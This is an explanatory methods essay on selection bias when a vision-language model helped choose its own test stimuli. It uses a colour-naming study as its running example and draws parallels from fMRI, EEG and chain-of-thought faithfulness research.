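# Held-out stimuli for testing what a model represents, when the model helped choose the stimuli

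## Why experimenters ask a model for its test stimuli, and what goes wrong

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. Researchers study what such a model perceives much as psychologists study people. They show it items called stimuli, such as images containing a coloured square, ask a question about each one and score the answers. Usually the experimenter alone picks the stimuli, but in some experiments the experimenter first checks which items the model handles reliably and builds the test from those.

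On a wheel of colours that all have the same lightness, each position can be marked by its hue angle, from 0 to 359 degrees. The experimenter chose six of those angles (5, 50, 95, 145, 245 and 310) because a small open model called Qwen3-VL-4B named the colours there with perfect consistency, as pink, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple. The model's consistency at those angles is therefore not evidence that it represents hue, because the selection rule guaranteed that result.

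Two explanations fit the perfect score equally well. The model may have an internal representation that tracks hue all the way round the wheel, in which case the six angles are ordinary samples of a general ability. Or it may name colours reliably only in certain parts of the wheel, and the experimenter has chosen angles from those parts. Further testing at the same six angles cannot distinguish between these explanations.

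The two explanations predict different results at a new angle such as 128°, which lies between yellow at 95° and green at 145° and is closer to green. If the model tracks hue, it should pick green when asked which of the six words is closest, and its mistakes should cluster near the boundary between yellow and green. If the experimenter picked convenient items, success at 145° is no reason to expect success at 128°. In the extreme version, where the model gets six colours right and answers at random everywhere else, its accuracy at new angles would fall to one in six. In milder versions, it would do well at some new angles and badly at others, with no pattern related to their position on the colour wheel.

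Both explanations can be partly true. A model might track hue fairly well at every angle and still score higher on the hand-picked ones. It is therefore worth measuring the selection gap, which is the mean score on the selected stimuli minus the mean score on the whole population of stimuli.

With colour there is good reason to expect a gap. *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (2026), a multilingual experiment in free colour naming, describes human colour categories as having stable centres and gradual, variable boundaries. An experimenter who keeps only the consistently named colours will therefore tend to keep the centres. Something similar shows up in models. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, asked several models to name the 330 colour chips of a classic naming study. One of them, GLM4.1V, agreed with human naming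 data on every one of the 111 most prototypical chips. On the full set its agreement was only 76% to 78%. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the answers for the full set came from two computational models of human naming and not from the same human data. Some of the drop may belong to the change of yardstick.)

### The running example

The six angles come from *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models* (Frontera Del Valle, 2026), a single-author preprint from September. The numbers are the author's own, and no independent check of them had appeared by early October. The paper is mainly about the answer format, meaning how the experimenter describes the alternatives to the model, for instance as colour words or as hue angles. The colour experiment is one of several, and it's useful here because the author saw the selection problem and planned for it.

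Each test image shows four coloured squares on a grey field. The prompt gives a location, such as bottom-centre, lists six possible answers and asks for the colour of the square at that location. A model that guesses at random will be right 16.7% of the time. The model has to find the right location as well as identify the colour, so it can answer wrongly by giving the colour of a different square.

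Before any of this comes calibration, the first stage, in which the model's own responses decide which stimuli or answer words the experimenter will use. It runs as follows:

1. The author renders one colour swatch every 5° around the wheel, which makes 72 angles.
2. Each angle gets three renders, with the square at different sizes and in different places. That comes to 216 images per model. For each image the model names the colour freely, without a list to choose from.
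3. An angle survives only if all three renders get the same word.
4. Neighbouring surviving angles with the same name form a run. The centre of each run becomes an anchor, and anchors must lie at least 40° apart.

An anchor is a stimulus value that calibration kept. The wheel is a circle in CIELAB, a standard colour space with one axis for lightness and two for colour. CIELAB's designers wanted equal numerical steps to look roughly equal to the human eye.

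The procedure strongly favours easy items. Requiring unanimity removes the angles where the name varies. Taking the centre of a run then puts the stimulus as far as possible from where the name changes, and the 40° rule keeps any two alternatives from looking much alike. A model could therefore do well on the resulting test with quite a coarse grasp of hue.

The bar is fairly low in another respect. The author ran every model with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so three agreeing renders show that a name survives changes of size and position but nothing about random variation between answers. Gomez-Villa and colleagues measured that variation by sampling 100 answers for each of 957 colours. A Qwen2.5 model had 14 stable names when at least half the answers for some colour had to agree on the name, and 2 when all 100 had to agree. GLM4.1V went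 only from 30 to 24. So the number of stable colour names a model has depends a good deal on how much agreement the experimenter requires, and more for some models than for others.

Frontera Del Valle states that testing at the calibrated angles cannot separate a real representation from a choice of colours the model "likes", and therefore scored the models on held-out stimuli, which are test stimuli that calibration did not use. The exclusion margin is the minimum distance that a held-out stimulus must keep from specified other stimuli, such as the anchors. A pre-committed generator is a rule for producing test stimuli that the experimenter fixes and records before seeing any test result. The answer key is the rule that says which response counts as correct for each stimulus. The key is easy to write at an anchor, because the model supplied the word itself, but at 128° somebody has to decide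 which response is correct.

### Why ask the model at all?

The author calibrates despite the trouble it causes, rather than using a fixed list of colour words, because a fixed label can differ from the model's. For example, a coordinate table lists the swatch with red, green and blue values of (238, 146, 146) as red, but Qwen3-VL-4B calls it pink.

The model's answer is the better one. Standard conversion formulas put the swatch at a CIELAB lightness of about 70, a chroma (strength of colour) of about 38 and a hue angle of about 23°. *The stability of colour-emotion associations across colour presentation modes and experimental settings* used standard printed samples of the basic colours. Its pink sample is almost the same colour as the swatch, with lightness 70.7, chroma 37.1 and hue 21.2°. Its red sample has a similar hue, 28.3°, but is much darker (44.8) and much stronger (63.3). Since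 every colour on the wheel has the same lightness, none comes close to that red. An answer key with "red" as the correct answer would therefore mark the model wrong for naming the colour correctly.

People don't agree about red on such wheels either. In *Ensemble percepts of colored targets among distractors are influenced by hue similarity*, observers sorted the hues of a similar circle into named categories, and only some used "red". The boundary between orange and yellow ranged from 46.5° to 70°, depending on the person.

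Among models, the disagreement is clear from the anchors. Frontera Del Valle calibrated five models separately on the same wheel. The table gives the angle of each anchor, with a dash where calibration left the model with no anchor of that name.

| Model | Pink | Red | Orange | Yellow | Green | Teal or cyan | Blue | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 5° | – | 50° | 95° | 145° | – | 245° | 310° |
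| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 340° | – | 55° | 100° | 140° | 185° (teal) | 245° | – |
| InternVL3-2B | 30° | – | – | 100° | 145° | 205° (cyan) | 255° | 310° |
| SmolVLM-2B | – | 30° | – | 105° | 145° | 205° (cyan) | 260° | 315° |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40° | – | – | – | 145° | – | 235° | 310° |

Green is the only anchor that all five models share, and they agree on its position to within one 5° step. Every model also keeps the word "blue", but its position ranges from 235° to 260°. Pink ranges over 60° among the four models that have it. The sharpest conflict is at 30°, where InternVL3-2B consistently labels the swatch pink and SmolVLM-2B consistently labels it red, so anyone using a single answer key would mark at least one of them wrong.

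Suppose the experimenter had used an ordinary list: red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple. None of the five models has a stable anchor for all six words. SmolVLM-2B and Qwen3-VL-4B each miss one, while LLaVA-1.5-7B misses three. The models might still succeed on such a list, because a model can often pick the nearest word from a menu even when it would never produce that word without one. But the list would suit some models better than others, and that difference would look like a difference in colour vision.

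The free naming data of Gomez-Villa and colleagues suggest the same for a larger sample of colours. The models in their vocabulary comparison shared 21 colour terms. GLM4.1V and MiniCPM used those terms for more than 88% of their answers, while Qwen2.5 and JanusPro used them for about half. For example, GLM4.1V labels a wide range of shades "blue", but Qwen2.5 uses separate terms for light blue and dark blue.

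The study nearly requires a vocabulary that suits each model, because it compares the same alternatives under two descriptions, words and hue angles. If a model scores badly with words because they don't suit it, a small difference between the two descriptions means nothing. The author therefore adds a capability gate, a minimum score that a model must reach in the control condition before anyone interprets the comparison. Here the control condition is the one with colour words, and the model must beat chance by at least 20 points.

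Per-model vocabularies create a problem separate from selection, because the models no longer take quite the same test. LLaVA-1.5-7B chooses from four names and the others choose from six, so it should get 25% right by guessing alone. The anchors also don't record how wide each run was. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that a broad human colour category such as green can take up far more of colour space than a narrow one such as yellow. Two models with a green anchor at 145° might well use the word for very different ranges of hue.

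### Behaviour and representation

A model's behaviour is its output for a given input. Its internal representations are found in its internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes between the image and the answer. Researchers disagree about which of those states count as representations. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the uses of the term in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into three levels. On the loosest, a state represents hue if it carries information about hue. A stricter definition requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the rest of the system could use. The strictest requires that the system actually uses it.

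From here on, a representational claim means a claim that a model encodes a property, such as hue, in a way that holds beyond the items tested. A naming test measures behaviour directly, so it can support a representational claim only by inference. The anchors do provide some evidence. Qwen3-VL-4B gives different names to the swatches at 5° and 145°, so some internal state must differ between them and must affect the answer. But testing six anchors doesn't show whether this extends to the other 354 whole-degree positions or only to those near each anchor.

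Failures are also hard to interpret. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that a wrong answer looks the same whether the model never encoded the colour or encoded it and failed to use it. To separate these cases, they trained a probe, a small secondary model that reads a property off another model's internal states. On questions about the colour, material and shape of objects in photographs, they estimate that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had encoded the evidence but not used it in 70.0% of its errors, with a lower bound of 61.0%. The bound depends on an assumption about how the probe responds when the evidence becomes easier or harder to see, so I would rely on the direction of this result more than the exact figures.

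A short list of names calls for the same caution, because a model with a small stable vocabulary may still hold a good deal of colour information in its internal states. LLaVA-1.5-7B kept only four anchors, yet *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) found a clear trace of colour in that model's internal states, in a task with colour words in coloured type on coloured backgrounds.

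Researchers who look inside the model still need new stimuli. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a 2019 blog post on language models, explains that researchers measure a probe's accuracy only on inputs outside its training set. Even then, a flexible probe can score well by memorising arbitrary labels for things it recognises, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe's training more than the model's representation.

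Changing the internal state and seeing how the answer changes gives stronger evidence. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues did this with three models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B from the table above, in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026). They computed a direction in the model's internal space for each of six colours, then swapped one direction for another while the model processed a photograph. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer was the substituted colour in 84.7% of attempts when the directions came from average internal states, compared with 3.7% when they came from a plain probe.

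They also computed directions for 100 hues around a different colour wheel. These formed a closed loop, with the hues that people call green bunched together. This favours the representation explanation, at least for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because something inside the model does vary with hue all the way round. However, the swapping experiment covered only six colours, and a bunched-up loop is compatible with poor discrimination in some regions. Measuring how accurately the model names colours at angles nobody selected still requires a behavioural test at such angles.

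## How much selection can change a score

The selection gap has an exact formula with a short derivation. Suppose we draw one stimulus at random from the whole population, say one of the 72 angles on the calibration grid. Let A be 1 if the model names its colour correctly and 0 if not, and let S be 1 if the experimenter kept the stimulus and 0 if not. E is an average over the population, and P is a proportion of it.

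1. The product AS is 1 only for stimuli that the experimenter kept and the model named correctly. The score on the kept stimuli is therefore E[AS] / P(S = 1).
2. The score on the whole population is E[A], so the selection gap is E[AS] / P(S = 1) − E[A].
3. Over a common denominator, this becomes (E[AS] − E[A] × P(S = 1)) / P(S = 1).

The numerator in step 3 is the covariance of A and S, which measures how strongly the two go together. So:

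> selection gap = Cov(A, S) / P(S = 1)

The derivation holds regardless of how the experimenter chose the stimuli or why some are easier than others. It also holds if A is a graded score instead of right or wrong.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the same identity for survey samples and describes it as a small variation on a result Hartley and Ross published in 1954. He then rewrites it as the product of the correlation between the outcome and selection, the standard deviation of the outcome, and √((1 − f)/f), where f is the share of the population in the sample.

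The gap is zero whenever one of those terms is zero. That happens if the experimenter keeps every stimulus, if the model does equally well on all of them, or if selection is uncorrelated with the outcome. Random selection makes the correlation zero on average, though any one draw of six angles will probably be slightly off. The gap can also be negative, for example when someone builds a test from items the model tends to get wrong.

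A weak correlation can produce a large gap if the experimenter keeps only a few stimuli. With six angles out of 72, the middle term is about 3.3. If the model's accuracy over all 72 angles is 72.5%, the standard deviation is about 0.45, and a correlation of 0.1 produces a gap of 15 points. A finer grid wouldn't help, because the formula depends on the share of stimuli kept, not their number. For the 2016 US election, Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and having one's answer recorded in the survey data. Even that would make the stated preferences of 2.3 million voters no more accurate than those of a random sample of about 400.

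### Luck and easy items

The identity gives the size of the gap, but the gap can have two quite different causes. An invented example separates them.

Suppose a model names half of the angles correctly 95% of the time and the other half only 50% of the time. The percentages refer to different renders of the same angle. Its accuracy over the whole population is then 72.5%. The experimenter writes down a correct word for every angle, shows the model three renders of each and keeps the angle only if all three get the correct word. (The calibration in the running example required only that the three words agree, and took the shared word as correct. Fixing the word beforehand makes it easier to say what the population score is.)

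An easy angle survives with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%. A hard one survives with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. Easy angles therefore make up about 87.3% of the kept set, although they are only half of the population. The experimenter could now report any of these scores:

- The three responses already collected at each kept angle score 100%, because any angle with a mistake is gone.
- Responses to new renders at the kept angles score 0.873 × 95% + 0.127 × 50%, which is 89.3%.
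- Responses to new renders at all the angles score 72.5%.

The drop from 100% to 89.3% is due to reused noise. Some angles were kept partly because the model was right by chance on those three renders, and scoring the same responses counts that luck again. The drop from 89.3% to 72.5% is due to stable item differences. The kept angles are easier for this model and will stay easier on retesting.

The identity produces the same split. The law of total covariance divides Cov(A, S) into a part between items and a part within items. The part between items, 0.082 here, arises because angles with higher accuracy are more likely to survive. The part within items, 0.053, comes from luck at a given angle. Dividing each by P(S = 1), which is 0.491, gives 16.8 points for stable differences and 10.7 points for reused noise. For new renders, the part within items is zero because luck in the old responses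 does not affect the new ones.

An experimenter might try to fix the problem by making calibration stricter. The next table shows the same example with different numbers of correct renders required.

| Correct renders required | Angles kept | Score on new renders at kept angles | Gap from reused noise | Gap from stable differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 79.5% | 20.5 points | 7.0 points |
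| 2 | 57.6% | 85.2% | 14.8 points | 12.7 points |
| 3 | 49.1% | 89.3% | 10.7 points | 16.8 points |
| 5 | 40.3% | 93.3% | 6.7 points | 20.8 points |
| 10 | 30.0% | 94.9% | 5.1 points | 22.4 points |

The two parts always add up to 27.5 points. A stricter rule reduces the effect of luck, so the reused responses show more accurately how the model performs at the kept angles. But it also means that more of the kept angles are easy, so performance at those angles is less representative of the rest of the wheel.

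Re-running the test on the kept stimuli can remove only the reused noise, and with greedy decoding it may not remove even that, because the model will give the same answer each time it sees the same image. The three calibration images would then score 100% on every run. The chance variation would come from which renders the experimenter drew, so only new renders at the kept angles would bring the score down to 89.3%. The remaining 16.8 points would stay until the experimenter tested other angles.

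### How far reused noise can go

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in about 100,000 small volumes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers often select the voxels that respond in some interesting way and then analyse them in more detail. If they use the same measurements for both steps, the noise that influenced the selection is reused in the analysis and can distort the result. Brain-imaging researchers have measured how large this distortion can be.

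Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, checked every fMRI paper that five leading journals published in 2008. Of the 134 papers, 57 contained at least one selective analysis whose result was not independent of the selection, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. The researchers did not conclude that all 57 were wrong, because the affected analysis was not always central to a paper's claim and the distortion may often have been small.

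To show that it can also be very large, they used an experiment in which people looked at pictures of objects. In one task people judged whether the object was animate, and in another whether it was pleasant. The analysis tried to work out from brain activity which category of object a person was seeing and which task they were doing. It ran as follows:

1. The researchers took all the measurements from a region involved in recognising objects and kept each voxel that showed a significant difference between any two conditions.
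2. They split the measurements in half, using the odd-numbered runs of the scanner for training and the even-numbered runs for testing.
3. They assigned each test pattern to whichever of two conditions had the more similar training pattern, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Accuracy was above 90% for both the category and the task. The same analysis also gave accuracy above 90% on numbers from a random generator. The split in step 2 came too late to guard against this, because step 1 had already used the test half to choose voxels whose random fluctuations happened to match across the two halves.

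When the researchers chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75% and remained significant. The task finding was therefore an artefact and the category finding was real but exaggerated, which nobody could have told from the original scores.

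Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend running the complete analysis, including the selection step, on pure noise. For colour naming, that would mean replacing the model with something that picks one of six words at random for every image. Three renders of the same angle would all get the same name with probability 1/36, so on average two of the 72 angles would pass calibration. This random namer would score 100% at those two angles if the experimenter reused the same responses, but would average 16.7% on new renders.

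They warn that passing such a check does not prove an analysis sound. For colour, the check can detect reused noise but not stable differences between items, because no angle is easier than another for a random namer.

How much selection changes a score also depends on the form of the selection. According to Kriegeskorte and colleagues, noise has less influence when the selected voxels must form one connected blob than when they can lie anywhere. Something similar is probably true of the anchors in the running example, because one lucky angle can't create a long run of the same name. But requiring a long run also favours easy angles, which adds to the stable differences.

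### Items that really are easier

The standard remedy in brain imaging is to select with one set of data and test with another. This works well when the claim is about the selected voxels, because the second set gives an unbiased measurement of them. But a claim about how a model represents hue covers the whole color wheel, so an unbiased measurement at six easy angles still overstates how well the model does at other angles.

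Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish distorted results from the selective reporting of accurate ones, comparing the first to retouching photographs and the second to showing only some of them. Their paper deals with distortion. They call selective reporting important too, but say it may have no solution. They add that researchers in brain imaging can reduce it by analysing every voxel. With colours, the corresponding step is to test angles that the selection did not favour.

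The running example suggests that stable differences can matter a good deal. Frontera Del Valle reports that when the answers are colour words, Qwen3-VL-4B scores near 99% at the calibration angles and about 84% at held-out angles. Reused noise can't explain the higher score, because calibration used a single coloured square and the test used new images with four. But the 15-point difference doesn't cleanly measure the selection gap, because the held-out angles came from bands near the anchors rather than the whole wheel, and the answer key was wrong at some of them.

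*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) provides a cleaner measurement from another field. A chain of thought is the reasoning that many language models write out before giving an answer, and it is faithful if it reflects the computation that actually produced the answer. Some researchers measure faithfulness only on questions that the model answered correctly, which is a form of selection by response, with S = 1 for a correct answer. Pan and Pan looked at 18 papers and found this practice in, for example, one study's analysis of shortcuts on university-level competition mathematics. Other papers selected by different criteria, such as whether the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. The 18 papers were not a systematic sample, so they don't show how common the practice is.

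To measure the gap, an experimenter needs the outcome for all the items, including those that selection would discard. Pan and Pan managed this with arithmetic problems made by a program:

1. Each problem is a network of whole-number operations in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. The model solves it step by step, and the researchers record whether the final answer is correct.
2. In a separate prompt, they replace one intermediate step with a new value and leave the rest of the problem alone.
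3. The program works out the correct answer to the edited problem. The model complies if it gives that answer.

The program can calculate the correct answer to an edited problem whether or not the model solved the original, so the researchers could compare the compliance rate over all problems with the rate over only those whose original version the model solved. Missing and unreadable answers to the edited problem count as failures to comply. The results below are for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company ZhipuAI, on 1,000 problems.

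| | Original correct | Original wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 299 | 208 | 507 |
| Did not comply | 216 | 277 | 493 |
| Total | 515 | 485 | 1,000 |

Compliance was 50.7% over all problems and 58.1% (299/515) over the correctly answered ones, a gap of 7.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 10.4). The identity gives the same gap, since the covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515, or about 0.038, and dividing it by 0.515 gives 0.074.

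Selection and outcome came from separate responses to different prompts, so reused noise should contribute little to this gap. GLM-5.3 generally handled the edit better on problems it had solved, as expected, because an edited problem shares most of its steps with the original. This makes the result a close parallel to testing new renders at angles that a model has already named well.

The other three models that made mistakes also had positive gaps, but the evidence for them is weaker. DeepSeek-v4-flash had a gap of 6.0 points on 300 problems, with an interval that barely excludes zero (0.2 to 11.8). The gaps for DeepSeek-v4-pro (2.4 points on 200 problems) and GLM-5.2 (1.6 points on 100) have intervals that include zero. Two more models solved every original problem for which they gave a usable answer. Selection kept all of those problems, so it follows from the identity that their gaps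 were exactly zero.

Difficulty may explain part of the gap, because a correct-only filter keeps the easier problems and models may comply more often on those. Pan and Pan tested this by grouping the problems by their number of editable operations, which ranged from 1 to 11. They then split the covariance into parts between and within groups, as in the invented example but with groups of problems in place of single angles. Differences between the groups accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap (interval 26.8% to 69.1%), or about 3.1 of the 7.4 points. The other 4.2 points arose among problems with the same number of editable operations, and the researchers could not explain them.

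The 42.8% is easy to overinterpret. When the researchers grouped the same problems by how far the edit moved the correct answer, the share between groups was 26.6%. The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. GLM-5.3 complied more often on problems with 11 operations (55.3%) than on those with 8 (41.5%), even though it solved fewer of the 11-operation originals. For DeepSeek-v4-flash, the share was 21.9%, with an interval that includes both zero and 100%.

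Pan and Pan also tried to correct for selection by giving more weight to correctly answered problems from groups where correct answers were rare. This removed only 23% to 34% of the gap. An experimenter with a set of easy colours could try a similar correction, perhaps by giving more weight to angles near a boundary between two names. The arithmetic result suggests that most of the gap could remain, because the weighting may account for only part of what makes an item easy.

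Theory was no better at predicting the size of the gap. Pan and Pan calculated how large it would be if a model either relied fully on its written reasoning or reached the answer by a shortcut, and the predicted gaps were 6 to 12 times larger than the measured ones.

The study's gaps all come from arithmetic problems, because the other kinds the researchers tried were too easy to produce enough mistakes. They did not test questions in ordinary language, where usually no program can supply the correct answer after an edit. When the model got the original problem wrong, compliance may reflect either faithful reasoning or coincidence. Leaving out missing answers changes the results slightly, lowering GLM-5.3's gap to 7.1 points and GLM-5.2's from 1.6 to 0.9. The researchers have not released the individual responses, so nobody else can yet repeat the full analysis.

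The paper used greedy decoding, but some of the services hosting the models still returned different responses to the same image. In those cases, the researchers kept the first complete response. Re-running identical images on a hosted model might therefore remove some reused noise, though this isn't guaranteed.

### Comparisons between conditions

Experimenters sometimes accept an inflated score because they only care about a difference between two conditions. If selection raised both scores equally, the difference would indeed be safe. The identity shows when that holds. Let D be the score with colour words minus the score with hue angles at a given stimulus. Replacing A with D gives:

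> change in the difference = Cov(D, S) / P(S = 1)

The difference is unbiased only if selection is uncorrelated with D, meaning that the average advantage of words over numbers is the same among the selected stimuli as among all the candidates.

The invented model names easy angles correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 50% of the time. Suppose that with numeric answers it scores 55% on the easy angles and 50% on the hard ones. Over the whole population, it scores 72.5% with words and 52.5% with numbers, a 20-point advantage for words. At the kept angles, it scores 89.3% with words on new renders and 54.4% with numbers, which raises the advantage to about 35 points. If the experimenter also reused the calibration responses for the word condition, the advantage would be nearly 46 points.

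Selection does this because it used the word responses. It favours angles where words work well, and in this example numbers gain almost nothing from those angles. Other numeric formats with the same average would give quite different results:

| Numeric score, easy angles | Numeric score, hard angles | Word advantage, whole population | Word advantage, kept angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 20 points | 34.9 points |
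| 75% | 30% | 20 points | 20.0 points |
| 95% | 10% | 20 points | 5.1 points |

In the middle row, the word advantage is 20 points on every angle, so selection leaves it unchanged. In the last row, it is zero on the easy angles and 40 points on the hard ones, so selection hides most of it. Choosing angles by words therefore doesn't always inflate the measured word advantage. The direction of the effect depends on how the numeric scores vary around the wheel, which the experimenter can't learn from the kept angles alone.

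Using the same noisy data to select items and to compare conditions can bias the comparison, even when every selected item has the same true difference. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed this by simulating a brain scan of 18,000 voxels under four conditions. A region of 100 voxels was equally active in conditions 1 and 2 and inactive in conditions 3 and 4. They selected voxels by the difference between conditions 1 and 4, correcting properly for the large number of tests. They then used the same data to compare conditions 1 and 2, where the true difference was zero.

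The comparison was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations and at the 0.01 level in 9, when a valid test would give about 5 and about 1. The selection step found roughly the right region each time. The excess significant results came from voxels at the region's edges, some of which were selected because random noise had raised their activity in condition 1. Selection did not favour voxels with high noise in condition 2, so condition 1 looked stronger.

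Selecting items by their combined score, to treat the two conditions alike, is better but isn't always enough. The covariance between the difference and the sum of the two scores, Cov(W − N, W + N), equals Var(W) − Var(N), where Var is the variance, W is the word score and N is the numeric score. It is zero only if the two scores vary equally from item to item. If word scores vary more, as in the first row of the table, selecting by the combined score will still tend to favour words. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe the same effect with noise. When an experiment has less data for one condition, that condition's measurements are noisier, and selecting by the sum favours voxels where the noise happened to raise them.

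The same bias can affect comparisons between models when each model's own responses determine its test items, because the selection gap can differ between models. Pan and Pan construct a hypothetical case in which one model has a true faithfulness of 45% and another 70%. With a correct-only filter, the models score 50.4% and 30.8%, which reverses their ranking. The case assumes a kind of shortcut use that Pan and Pan did not detect in their main runs, so it shows only that a reversal is possible. Comparing five vision-language models, each tested only at its own anchors, would carry the same risk.

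Frontera Del Valle compared colour words with hue angles at held-out stimuli. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 83.8% when it chose a number from a list that paired each number with a colour word. It scored 53.8%, about 30 points lower, when the list paired each number with a hue angle and the prompt explained once which angle went with which word. The difference at the anchors is hard to guess. The score with words would have been about 15 points higher, but the score with hue angles might also have risen, because the options were the anchor angles and one of them would have matched the square exactly.

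## Choosing stimuli that the selection did not use

Testing the claim about hue takes angles other than the six anchors. Choosing them needs some care, because calibration covered the whole wheel and every angle is close to one that the model has already named. The decisions are easiest to make in this order:

1. Name the population that the claim covers. It might be every hue at one lightness, every colour a screen can show or the colours of objects in photographs.
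2. List every stimulus that calibration used, including those it dropped. In the running example that means 216 images at 72 angles, and not just the six anchors.
3. Choose the unit to hold out, such as single images, angles or whole colour categories.
4. Set the exclusion margins, and state which stimuli each one is measured from.
5. Count the stimuli that remain and check where they lie.

Step 5 is easy to skip, but in the running example it changes what the held-out score means.

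### Working through the study's rule

Hue angles wrap round at 360°, so plain subtraction can give the wrong distance. The circular distance between two angles a and b is the shorter way round:

> d(a, b) = min(|a − b|, 360 − |a − b|)

For example, 354 and 5 differ by 349, but the two colours are only 11° apart.

Frontera Del Valle committed to a rule before writing the program that applied it (the next section explains why the timing matters). Under this rule, a held-out angle must meet three conditions:

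- It is a whole number of degrees, 10° to 20° from an anchor.
- It is not on the 5° calibration grid.
- It is at least 20° from every other anchor.

The green anchor at 145°, for example, has 11 whole-degree angles on each side at distances of 10° to 20°. Because the anchor is a multiple of 5, the angles at distances of 10°, 15° and 20° are on the grid and are excluded. That leaves 16 candidates: 126–129 and 131–134 on one side, and 156–159 and 161–164 on the other. The six anchors together have 96 candidates. A program that subtracted angles without accounting for the wrap at 360° would find only 88, because it would miss the eight between 346° and 354°. The study reports 24 held-out angles, a quarter of the candidates.

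The third condition never removes any angles, because calibration already kept the anchors at least 40° apart. An angle within 20° of one anchor must therefore be at least 20° from all the others. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the angle that comes closest to failing the condition is 24°, which is 19° from pink and 26° from orange.

The second condition is also weaker than it appears, because the 10° margin separates the held-out angles from the anchors but not from the calibration stimuli in general. Any whole-degree angle off a 5° grid is 1° or 2° from an angle on it. For example, 128° is 17° from the anchor at 145°, but calibration showed the model 130° three times, and those two angles give almost the same colour. At lightness 70 and chroma 38, the values for the pink swatch discussed earlier, the standard formulas give red, green and blue values of about (147, 182, 115) for 128° and (145, 182, 117)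 for 130°, compared with about (124, 185, 130) for the anchor.

How much this matters depends on what calibration did with the neighbouring angles. The model's weights did not change, so it cannot have learned the colour at 130°. What calibration did was determine the experimenter's choice of anchors, and each anchor is the centre of a run of consistently named angles. If the green run extended 20° on both sides, the model had already said "green" every time at the grid angles next to all 16 green candidates. If the run was narrow, the same candidates lie outside it. A fixed 10° margin can therefore give a fairly easy test for one colour and a hard one for another. (At seven of the 24 held-out angles the model used a different word altogether, which made the answer key wrong. A later section deals with that.)

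The rule also leaves large parts of the wheel untested. Between green at 145° and blue at 245°, the green candidates end at 164° and the blue candidates start at 226°, so the 61 whole-degree angles from 165° to 225° can never be chosen. Three of the other four models have a stable name for a colour in that range, either teal at 185° or cyan at 205°.

Of the 360 whole-degree angles, 288 are off the grid. For Qwen3-VL-4B they happen to divide into three equal groups:

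| Distance from the nearest anchor | Off-grid angles | Can the rule select them? |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10° | 96 | No |
| 10° to 20° | 96 | Yes |
| More than 20° | 96 | No |

The held-out score of about 84% is for the middle group. Suppose the model scores 99% on the first group, as it did on the anchors. If it only guesses on the last group, its average over all 288 angles is about 67%. If it does as well there as on the middle group, the average is 89%. The held-out test can't narrow that range because it includes no angles from the last group.

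The problem is worse for models with fewer anchors, because the rule tests less of their colour wheel. It tests the smallest part for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has the fewest stable colour names. That model has four anchors, so the rule gives it 64 candidates and leaves 160 of the 288 off-grid angles more than 20° from any anchor.

### What happens when the unit is too small

An experimenter could have held out individual images instead of angles, for example by calibrating on a random two-thirds of the 216 images and testing on the rest. About nine in ten test images would then show an angle, and therefore a colour, that calibration had also used.

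Researchers using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, have made this mistake with a widely used dataset. Ten people each looked at 72 images, 12 from each of six categories such as human faces and animal bodies. Each person saw every image 72 times, which gave 5,184 recordings per person. Researchers use these recordings to train decoders, which are programs that predict from a single recording which category the person was looking at.

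Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, found 19 papers that used the dataset this way. In 18 of them (the abstract says 16), the researchers trained and tested their decoders on separate recordings of the same images. A decoder could score well by learning the responses to particular pictures, without learning anything general about the category.

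To measure the effect, Kilgallen and colleagues tested each trained decoder in two ways:

1. They set aside one image from each category and trained the decoder on recordings of the other 66.
2. They tested it on further recordings of those 66 images.
3. They tested the same decoder on recordings of the six images it had never met.
4. They repeated this until every image had been among the six.

They also ran the whole procedure with 12 meaningless categories. Each contained one image from every real category, so nothing a decoder learned about them would apply to a new image. The table gives results for a simple linear decoder (LDA) and two neural networks.

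| Decoder | Real categories, same images | Real categories, new images | Meaningless categories, same images | Meaningless categories, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 39.8% | 35.4% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| EEGNet | 49.2% | 42.9% | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| ADCNN | 51.3% | 43.3% | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

All 14 decoders did better on images they had trained on, by 1.4 to 7.9 points. On the meaningless categories, 13 of the 14 were significantly above chance with those images, and none were with new ones. Accuracy on the real categories stayed well above chance with new images, so the result was genuine, though the usual way of splitting the data had exaggerated it.

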